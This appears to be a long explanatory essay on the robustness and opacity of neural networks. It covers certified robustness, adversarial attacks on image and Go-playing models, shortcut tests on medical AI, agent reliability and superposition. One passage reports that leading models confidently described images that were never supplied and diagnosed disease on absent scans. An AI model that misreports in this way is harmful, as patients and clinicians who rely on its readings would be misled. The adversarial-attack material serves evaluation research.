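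Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a mathematical guarantee of robustness from a network that nobody understands. Their method makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A trained network classifies all the copies, and the most common answer becomes the answer for the original photograph. The noise is much larger than the changes an attacker would make, so it tends to mask them.

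If the most common answer has a share pA of the votes and the runner-up has a share pB, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker alters the photograph by less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, 99% of the area under the curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

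The size of an alteration here is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an alteration of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

The proof assumes the worst about the network. When an attacker alters the photograph by a length d, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. The network got 1% of the old cloud wrong. Since the location of those errors is unknown, the proof assumes they all lie in the direction the attacker is moving. The right answer's share then falls from 0.99 to Φ(2.33 − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a share. The share is 0.91 when d is 0.5 and 0.63 when d is 1. It reaches one half, where the vote could flip, when d is about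 1.16. A real network does at least this well. The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's path.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the network works. Cohen and colleagues thought sophisticated reasoning about a large network's decision boundaries was infeasible. Methods that analysed the network's internals had not worked on any network big enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Smoothing worked there because it needs only samples of the network's outputs. On ImageNet, 49% of the test photographs got a correct answer guaranteed to hold for changes up to length 0.5. The figure fell to 37% at length 1 and 12% at length 3. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the photographs harder to recognise, so accuracy on unaltered photographs dropped from 67% in the version tuned for length 0.5 to 44% in the version tuned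 for length 3.

These figures show that such a guarantee is possible, but they date from 2019 and are a poor guide to the best now achievable. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that combined smoothing with adversarial training to get guarantees that cover larger alterations, and that extended smoothing to other kinds of alteration. It also mentions a series of negative results about smoothing.

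### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee is that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. If the network calls a malignant tumour harmless on 99% of the noisy copies, that wrong answer also gets a certificate. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but someone using the system on a new scan does not know whether its answer is correct.

A certificate also covers only alterations that are small when measured pixel by pixel. A sticker on a stop sign might turn 1,000 pixel values from white to black, which is an alteration of length about 32, far beyond any of the guarantees above. Rotating a photograph slightly or taking it in snow can easily change the pixels by as much. Each certificate applies to only one photograph. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images will need their own certificates, and the share that are both correctly classified and certified may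 be lower.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. This took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, and each certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Answering without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker could make it decline more often. If the system declines to classify a medical scan, a radiologist can read it instead, but a self-driving car at speed may have nobody to take over.

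For a photograph with a certificate, the network still meets the definition of robustness exactly. The target is the answer, the domain is every alteration shorter than R, and the tolerance is zero. Whether the system as a whole counts as robust depends on whether the buyer can accept a drop from 67% to a guaranteed 49%, and for most high-stakes uses that would be far too much. But the logical question needs only one clear case of robustness without understanding, and each certified photograph is one. (Engineers can also prove some things about learned controllers without being able to interpret them.)

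### The other two combinations

A model can be brittle without being opaque. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network that read handwritten digits by changing the value of every pixel by 0.25. The network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. The same attack on a simple linear classifier for all ten digits, which is a readable model, produced errors on 99.9% of the images, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

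Adversarial training then cut the deep network's error rate under this attack to 17.9%. This is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because it shows only that one kind of attack usually failed. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

Shrinking the linear classifier to ten inputs gives a model that is both readable and robust. If each weight has a size of about 0.32, moving every input by 0.02 in the worst direction lowers a score of +1 only to 0.94. One can calculate this directly, without sampling noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues note that the smallest change that can flip a linear classifier's answer, measured by Euclidean length, equals the size of the score divided by the Euclidean length of its weight vector. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that tiny changes can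 flip the answer when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector.

The classifiers with ten and 10,000 inputs both have weight vectors of length 1, so for a score of +1 the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length 1 in each. By this measure they are equally robust. But moving every input by 0.02 produces a change of length 0.06 in the small classifier and 2 in the large one. The large classifier is therefore brittle if every input can drift slightly, for example because every sensor has a small error, but robust if the total length of the change is limited to less than 1.

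### When readable models are also more robust

Some evidence suggests that readability and robustness tend to go together. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) studied models that predict how experts will rate film music for eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. They compared two ordinary networks with a concept bottleneck model, which first estimated seven musical qualities, such as dissonance and melodiousness, and then computed each emotion rating as a weighted sum of them. One of the ordinary networks had the same layers as the concept bottleneck model but was not trained on the musical qualities, to test whether the layers alone made a difference. The researchers also made adversarially trained versions of both ordinary networks, and trained every model ten times from different starting weights.

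They then altered the recordings slightly to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The ordinary networks' errors grew the most. The readable model's errors grew about as much as those of the adversarially trained networks, although it had not been trained on altered recordings. On unaltered music, the readable model was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary networks. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks did no better than the readable model, at 0.67 and 0.66.

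Readability may not be the reason. The readable model learned the musical qualities from 5,000 rated excerpts, whereas the ordinary networks learned only from the 360 excerpts in the film music collection. The comparison with an identical set of layers rules out the layers as the explanation, but not the extra data or the extra task. Hoedt and colleagues stress that they tested only one readable model on one task.

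Even a much larger study with the same result would not show that opacity and brittleness are inseparable, because correlated properties can still occur separately. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but some people are short and heavy. MYCIN and the smoothed network each have one of the two properties without the other. Brittleness also varied within the concept bottleneck design, which resisted small alterations to music but failed when the colours of the digits changed.

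The link between explainability and robustness may be positive in some settings and negative in others. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) treats the two as separate goals that can interfere with each other. It notes that adversarial training often makes the features of image models easier to interpret but can make models for other kinds of data harder to explain. If the two properties did rise together across many models and tasks, someone choosing between two untested systems could reasonably expect the one that is easier to interpret to be harder to fool, but would still have to test it on the changes in input it was likely to meet.

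## Testing a model for brittleness

An evaluator can measure a model's brittleness without understanding how it works, using only its inputs, its outputs and a record of the conditions. The hospital group with five makes of X-ray machine, for example, would first write down the machines, kinds of patient and image quality it plans to use the model with. It would then list changes that should not affect a reading, such as a switch to another machine, a slight blur, or a patient lying at a small angle, and compare the model's accuracy with and without each change. Next it would search for the worst combination of these changes, because blur and angle together may reduce accuracy far more than either does alone. Finally, it would ask the developer to retrain the model several times from new random starting weights, and repeat the tests on each copy.

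Before it sees any results, the group should also decide how large a drop it will tolerate. Otherwise, it may be tempted to accept whatever drop it finds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results in advance for AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a series of actions. It also keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

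The most common error is to test only average accuracy. Suppose the fifth make of machine produces 2% of the group's images, and the model reads only 50% of those correctly, compared with 94% of images from the other four makes. Its average accuracy is then 93.1%, less than one point below 94% and within the group's tolerance of two points. Someone who checked only the average would not discover that the model's readings for patients imaged on the fifth make are no better than chance.

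### Corrupted images and unfamiliar hospitals

The easiest way to test a model for brittleness is to corrupt images that already have correct labels. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection, consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather and similar faults. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives results on it for 36 vision models. On average, these corruptions did about three times as much harm as random perturbations, and they harmed the most affected model almost six times as much as the least affected. Two models with similar ordinary accuracy can therefore perform very differently in bad weather. But simulated fog only approximates real fog, and the collection includes only faults that its creators thought to simulate. If a developer trains a model on the same kinds of fault, it will also do better on the test than on faults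 the test leaves out.

To test for natural distribution shift, an evaluator collects new cases from a place, period or population that the training data did not cover. The hospital group might use scans from a hospital it has just bought. This can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but the results are harder to interpret. If accuracy falls, the reason could be different machines, sicker patients or doctors who label borderline scans differently. The new cases may also be more difficult, so it helps to have doctors read them too.

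Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading AI systems on 32 real cases from medical practice, including the patients' own images. Most medical tests for language models use questions from licensing exams instead. Nineteen physicians reviewed all 224 grades. The main complaint was that the systems stopped reading an image at the first finding, which is dangerous for a patient with more than one problem. The test is small, so each case is worth about three percentage points. One of the three researchers also works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the 28 cases it has not published.

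### Searching for the worst case

Random changes are a poor way to find the worst case, as the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs showed. Evaluators therefore use an algorithm to search for the most damaging alteration below a fixed size. The search forms the inner part of a formula that also describes adversarial training:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and ε the largest alteration allowed. θ is the network's weights, and the loss L is high when the network's answer is wrong. The evaluator keeps the weights fixed and looks for the δ that maximizes the loss. In adversarial training, the developer then adjusts the weights to minimize E, the average of these worst losses. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network still gets right after the evaluator's search.

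RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares networks by robust accuracy. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets an attack change every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 steps. An ordinary network on the list classifies 94.8% of unaltered photographs correctly and 0% of altered ones. The best defence published in 2018 reached 44% on altered photographs. By early 2024 the top network had reached 71%, with 93.3% on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew 98 networks from this ranking to study how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making networks robust. The newest dated from 2024, so the leaderboard shows real progress up to then but provides little evidence about the two years since. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, the study found only 30 networks, and the permitted change there is half as large.

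Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper limit, because a better search might find more failures. A certificate gives a lower limit. One network on the list has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the strongest attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. Most networks have no such proof, so the reliability of their estimates depends on the quality of the search.

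Researchers have often trusted a defence because weak attacks failed against it. Some defences only make it hard for an attack to find which direction to move in, without removing the model's errors. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2%. To prevent such mistakes, RobustBench restricts the designs it accepts and tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods with no settings that a defence's designer could choose badly. Even AutoAttack can be too weak, as with one network that scored 71.3% against it but only 64.2% when evaluators also tried alterations they had worked out on a related network.

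The ranking also depends on ε, because the network most robust to small alterations may not be the most robust to larger ones. Neither a bounded search nor a certificate covers changes outside the bound, such as a rotation of the photograph.

### Go programs against new opponents

An evaluator can look for a game-playing model's worst case by training an opponent to beat it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In 2023, researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, although amateurs could easily beat that opponent. The opponent got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that human players readily learn to see.

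Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new opponents against each. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The improved KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But after more training, which used 8% as much computation as the defence, the opponent won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same trick. Another opponent won 91% by exploiting a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. After the developer added examples of the newer attacks to KataGo's training, a further opponent won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move.

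For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of its games when the program examined 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The third defence replaced the type of network inside the program, in case the old type caused the weakness. The program with the new network lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

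Tseng and colleagues class most of the reliable attacks as versions of the ring attack, although *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of this work, describes several of the attacks as qualitatively new. Their classification makes the defences look weaker, because the program was trained on many rings and still misjudged rings with slightly different stones inside.

The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack. They also took few resources to implement and worked against any opponent that did not change. An evaluator who had tested them only against the original opponent would have concluded that the problem was solved, so a fair test has to let the attacker adapt to the defence.

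### Right answers without the picture

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass all these tests if the shortcut survives the changes. To detect the shortcut, an evaluator can remove the information the model should need and check whether it still answers correctly. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested six models this way on multiple-choice questions from medical journals. They selected 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Random guessing would give 20%.

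| Model | With image | Image removed | With image, options in a new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 70.3 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 64.0 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 46.9 |

Four of the models did much better than chance without the image, so they were using clues in the wording or the options, or had memorized questions from their training data. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%. GPT-4o scored lowest because it usually refused to answer, which is what a patient would want. The models were instructed to reply only with an option, which may explain some of the guessing.

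Gu and colleagues conclude that models change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. Their results support this mainly for questions without images, where reordering the options cut GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%. With the image present, reordering lowered only o4-mini's accuracy. A harder test replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. This suggests that the models had linked certain answers to certain questions, though some of the new images may have been harder to read.

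Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford found the same problem in newer models (*Mirage*, 2026). They removed the images from six widely used tests, three of them medical, and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Lucky guesses can explain some of that, but not most of it. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

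On a separate set of questions asked without images, the leading models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans they had not supplied, it reported disease far more often than a normal result, and some of these diagnoses would call for immediate treatment. If a scan fails to upload and the system gives no warning, a healthy person could therefore end up in hospital.

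To find out how much of a test a model could pass from text alone, the Stanford researchers trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. On the questions held back from training, it beat every leading model, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence either way about whether a model can read an X-ray, because the model could have relied on clues in the text alone or used them together with the image.

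Test designers often try to remove questions that can be answered without the image by asking a model to guess without it and dropping those it gets right. Without an image, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when the question implied that an image was there, so this method misses some of these questions. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) instead changes the wording in a way that should matter, pairing a correct description of a medical image with one in which a single medical term is wrong. Four specialised medical models that had done very well on other tests did poorly enough on this one to raise doubts about whether they understood the images.

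Newer models are only somewhat better on these tests. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy under stress rose only modestly from one generation to the next. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes described missing images more often than its predecessors did. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so a hospital would have to repeat the tests on any model it planned to buy.

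### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem that retrained copies are tested for. Training is underspecified when the data allow many models that score equally well on held-back examples but behave differently in use. For example, when the digits' colour matched their parity, a network could learn to identify odd digits by their shape or by their green colour. Both rules give perfect scores on images from the same collection, so the score doesn't show which one the network has learned. Which rule it learns may depend on the random starting weights.

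Suppose the hospital group's developer trains ten copies of its model, all of which score 94% on held-back scans. On scans from the fifth make of machine, the copies might range from 80% to 93%. The developer could pick the best copy, but the wide range is a warning that the training data do not determine how the model should treat that machine, and that the next update could perform as badly as the worst copies. Testing a single copy would not reveal this, and neither would testing all ten on the other four makes, because underspecification shows up only under conditions where the possible rules give different results. For the largest models, few buyers could afford to retrain even one copy.

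### Repeating a success

An AI agent can fail even when nothing about its task has changed. Evaluators check this by giving it the same task several times. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. In three attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, but its chance of succeeding every time is 0.7³, or 34.3%. A developer could therefore advertise the first figure while a customer experiences the second.

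This calculation assumes that the agent has a 70% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but both of its figures are 70%. It is far easier to use safely, because its owner can find out which tasks not to give it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that an agent solves every time, sometimes and never. A single run cannot separate these groups, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that researchers too often report a success rate based on one run.

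*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton, is the broadest study of the question. It covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, and removing these raised the agents' accuracy considerably. Evaluators should therefore check the answer key before attributing a failure to the model.

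For each task, the Princeton group calculated consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers switched off the random choice of words where possible. They also reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random. Most agents handled tool failures and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others.

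Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved a little on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones, while accuracy rose much faster. The newest models handled reworded instructions modestly better, broke the airline's rules less often, and stated confidence levels that matched their success rate more closely. The study used only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so a better-designed agent might do better.

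*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), which includes newer models, gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of data analysis tasks, in which an agent must sometimes go ahead, sometimes change course and sometimes stop. On the tasks where it should stop, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts whenever it succeeded in one. On the tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on only 11% of tasks. Agents that failed one of these tasks mostly failed it again when they repeated it, so they lacked ability rather than consistency.

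### Whether scale cures brittleness

Many people in AI expect brittleness to fade as developers build larger models, train them on more data and give them more computing time before they answer. There is good evidence that size and data help in adversarial training. One method on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list used 100 million synthetic images to train networks of three sizes. Robust accuracy rose from 58.5% for the smallest to 63.4% for the next and 66.1% for the largest, which still failed on about a third of the photographs. With another method, extra data raised a large network's robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. All these networks were trained on altered images, so the figures do not show that scale helps without such training.

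The Go results are the best evidence that ability alone does not make a model robust. KataGo was already superhuman, and the rules of Go limit what an attacker can do, yet it lost to opponents that amateurs could beat. More computation per move helped in some cases. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. But a different opponent, trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the program, still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

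The Princeton group found that larger language models were generally more robust and better at judging their own chances of success, but that smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to tackle a task and so varies more between attempts. The formula for consistency may also contribute, because it gives a score of 1 both to an agent that always fails and to one that always succeeds. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0. Its score would return to 1 if it solved the task every time, so enough ability would eventually bring consistency, but the models of mid-2026 had not reached that level.

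Tseng and colleagues doubt that greater average ability and simple defences will be enough. They see more promise in training on a much wider range of attacks, but the obstacle is the amount of computing needed to find them. Their nine-round defence used 18 times as much computing to train the attackers as to train the program to resist them.

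## Whether opacity and brittleness share a cause inside the network

Tests of a network's inputs and outputs can show how often it fails, but not why. Noack, Ahern and colleagues write in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that researchers used to assume a network's opacity had nothing to do with how easily an attacker could fool it. Since 2018, several groups have found signs of a connection. Some attribute both problems to patterns in the data that people cannot see and that a small alteration can erase. Others attribute them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Nearly all the evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are only one form of brittleness.

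### Patterns that people cannot see

In this research, a feature is anything in the input that a network detects and uses, from a patch of fur to the idea of a car. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues measured which parts of an image matter most to a network by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would raise its loss. Maps of the most important pixels often look like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they lined up with the parts of the image that people consider important. They suggested that a network can resist small alterations only if it relies on features that those alterations leave intact. Human vision also ignores such alterations, so the network comes to work more like it.

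Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that the patterns people miss can still be informative. They altered photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, until a network misclassified them, and then labeled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. For example, a photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained on these photographs learned to classify unaltered ones. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like to a network.

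They called such patterns non-robust features, because they help predict the label in ordinary images but do not survive a small alteration. Unlike a shortcut, such as the hook at the edge of an X-ray, which has no real connection with pneumonia, a non-robust feature can have a real connection with the label. A faint texture might be a real feature of cats everywhere and still be easy to tamper with.

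A network that relies on non-robust features is easy to fool, because an attacker can erase or reverse them. It is also hard to understand, because people cannot see what it is responding to. If adversarial training makes a network give up these features, it should become easier to understand as well as more robust. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2019) found that adversarially trained networks have neurons that match concepts people recognise.

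Noack and colleagues tested the link in the other direction, by training networks to have sensible maps and checking whether this made them more robust. If an attacker alters an image by δ, the output changes by roughly Jδ, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each pixel. Making every entry of J small protects the network, but if they were all zero, the network would ignore the image. A robust network therefore has to limit its sensitivity, and Noack and colleagues conjectured that it does best to remain sensitive to features that people find meaningful.

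Researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, penalizing large gradients and any mismatch between the network's saliency map, which shows how much each pixel affects the output, and a target map. These networks resisted attacks better than networks trained with another method that penalized only large gradients. Smoothing the target maps by averaging them over noisy copies of each image improved resistance further, especially against large alterations to the images.

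The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, so the new networks may have copied its robustness along with its maps. Noack and colleagues take the benefit of smoother maps as a sign that copying is not the whole explanation. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The method is also not a practical defence, because it requires a network that is already robust.

All these studies judge a network's interpretability by whether its maps look sensible or its neurons match familiar concepts. This is a modest standard, because a network could meet both criteria and an expert could still be unable to say why it gave a particular output. A map that highlights a dog's ears shows that the network is sensitive to the ears but not how it uses them. Attackers can also manipulate some of these maps.

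### How overlapping features interfere

Non-robust features explain which patterns a network relies on, but not how it stores them. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store features in superposition, and that this might help explain adversarial examples.

The activity of a layer with 20 neurons is a list of 20 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with 20 dimensions. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature as a direction in that space. If the features present in an image have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and directions f₁, f₂ and so on, the layer's activity is

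h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Only 20 directions can be at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions, but many more can be *nearly* at right angles. A network can therefore store 100 features in 20 neurons if it accepts some overlap. To find out how strongly feature j is present, a later layer measures how far the activity extends in the direction fⱼ. With directions of length 1, the reading is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every other feature i

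The term fᵢ · fⱼ is the overlap between two features, which is 0 if they are at right angles. The sum, called interference, is a false signal that the other features add to the reading of feature j. In an ordinary image most features are absent, so most of the aᵢ are zero and the interference is small. The network can also learn to remove minor interference by subtracting a small amount from each reading and setting negative results to zero.

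An attacker can get past this protection by making many small leaks add up. Suppose that feature i overlaps a target feature by εᵢ and that the attacker raises feature i by δᵢ. The false signal in the target is then

δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … = Σ δᵢεᵢ

Suppose a network for reading road signs has a feature for speed limits, and 100 unrelated features, such as foliage and brickwork, each overlap it by 0.1. An attacker who raises one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the speed limit feature, but raising all 100 adds 0.5. If each feature instead moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the total change would typically be about 0.05. Subtracting 0.1 from every feature's value would usually remove the random change completely, but would leave 0.4 of the attacker's false signal. The false signals that remain become inputs to the next layer, where the same thing can happen again.

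Small effects add up as they do in the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, but here they add up across features inside the network as well as across pixels. As with that classifier, the attacker's advantage depends on how one measures the size of an alteration. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05, the overlaps raise the largest possible false signal from 0.05 to 0.55. If the limit is instead a total Euclidean length of 0.5, the attacker can raise the speed limit feature by 0.5 directly, and by only about 0.71 with the help of the overlaps.

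Superposition would also make networks hard to interpret. When features outnumber neurons, a single neuron has to help represent several features, so its activity alone does not reveal which one is present. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. It would explain why the alterations look like noise, since they affect many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. It would also explain why adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Superposition lets a network store more, so if the training reduces superposition, it also reduces the network's capacity.

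### Toy networks and a real one

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks trained to compress 100 numbers, each representing one feature, into 20 neurons and then reconstruct the original 100. Because the features are known, one can measure exactly how many the network stores per neuron. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since rarer features are easier to pack together. They trained 30 of these networks, then altered the inputs by 10% of their average length to make the reconstructions worse.

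The networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks that Gorton and Lewis calculated from the known features, following Elhage and colleagues. With a more standard attack, the overall trend was similar, but vulnerability dropped sharply where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. When two features point in opposite directions, the presence of one produces a negative value for the other, which the network treats as zero. The two can therefore share a dimension with little interference, so vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

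These networks also received different data, because changing how often features appear changes the inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend, not created it. They also adversarially trained a second set of toy networks, which stored fewer features per neuron than ordinary networks did for the same kind of data. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

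Gorton and Lewis then tested ResNet18, a widely used image network, in versions that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so they estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of candidate features and tries to reconstruct a layer's activity from only a few of them at a time. The more features a layer packs together, the worse the reconstruction should be. The autoencoders reconstructed activity in the more robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which suggests that these versions had less superposition. The evidence is indirect, because a layer whose activity varied in fewer ways might also be easier to reconstruct.

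Altered images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. This is consistent with a strong attack pushing many features at once, but an autoencoder might also need more features to describe any image unlike those it was trained on.

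The ResNet18 experiment could test only whether robustness affects superposition. To test whether superposition makes real networks easy to fool, researchers would have to change the superposition and then measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to do this in a real network.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by building networks with a narrow layer just before the final answer. The narrower the layer, the more the directions for different classes have to overlap. In a simple network of this kind, they could calculate the most damaging alteration from the overlaps alone. They then ran a standard attack, which searched for damaging alterations without using that calculation. The alterations it found pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones,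 scoring between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random alterations score about 0.

The overlaps also help explain why an alteration that fools one network often fools another. As the arrangements of features in different simple networks became more similar, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on larger image classifiers with a narrow layer had the structure the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence about how much of those classifiers' vulnerability comes from superposition.

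Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs supports the second point, because it is easy to fool but stores no hidden features.

### Robust networks with more superposition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. This is evidence against superposition being the main cause of adversarial examples, because if it were, adversarial training should always reduce it.

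They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features in a different way. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the layer's total activity and then the number of "effective features",

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this effective number of features, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, so a layer with five effective features in two neurons scores 2.5. On toy networks, where the true values are known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with them.

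Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of many sizes to classify digits, clothing and tiny photographs. When a network had only two classes to tell apart, adversarial training increased its number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes the number usually fell, by as much as 60%. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 neurons lost features however easy the task was, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Networks seem to add features that help them resist attacks when they have spare capacity, and to have to drop features when they don't.

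In a single ResNet-18 trained on tiny photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. When the researchers made the whole network a quarter as wide, the growth in the deep layers disappeared.

These results seem to contradict Gorton and Lewis, who studied the same design of network. But their network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories instead of ten, a much harder task for a network of the same size. Bereska and colleagues would expect a hard task to reduce superposition. The two groups also measured different things. A count of effective features does not show how much those features interfere with one another, so a robust network might store more features in a safer arrangement, like the opposite pairs in the toy networks.

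That would preserve a weaker form of the theory. If only the arrangement matters, researchers cannot predict a network's robustness from the amount of superposition, and they do not yet have a good way to measure the arrangement in a real network. Some results fit neither account. In some cases, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, and Bereska and colleagues could not explain why. They warn that the feature count depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is useful for comparing networks, but is not a literal number of features.

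The findings also make it harder to explain why robust networks look more interpretable. If the only reason were that they store fewer features, networks that gained features should not look more interpretable. Perhaps adversarial training replaces features people cannot recognise with ones they can, whether the total number rises or falls, but Bereska and colleagues did not measure interpretability and leave the question open.

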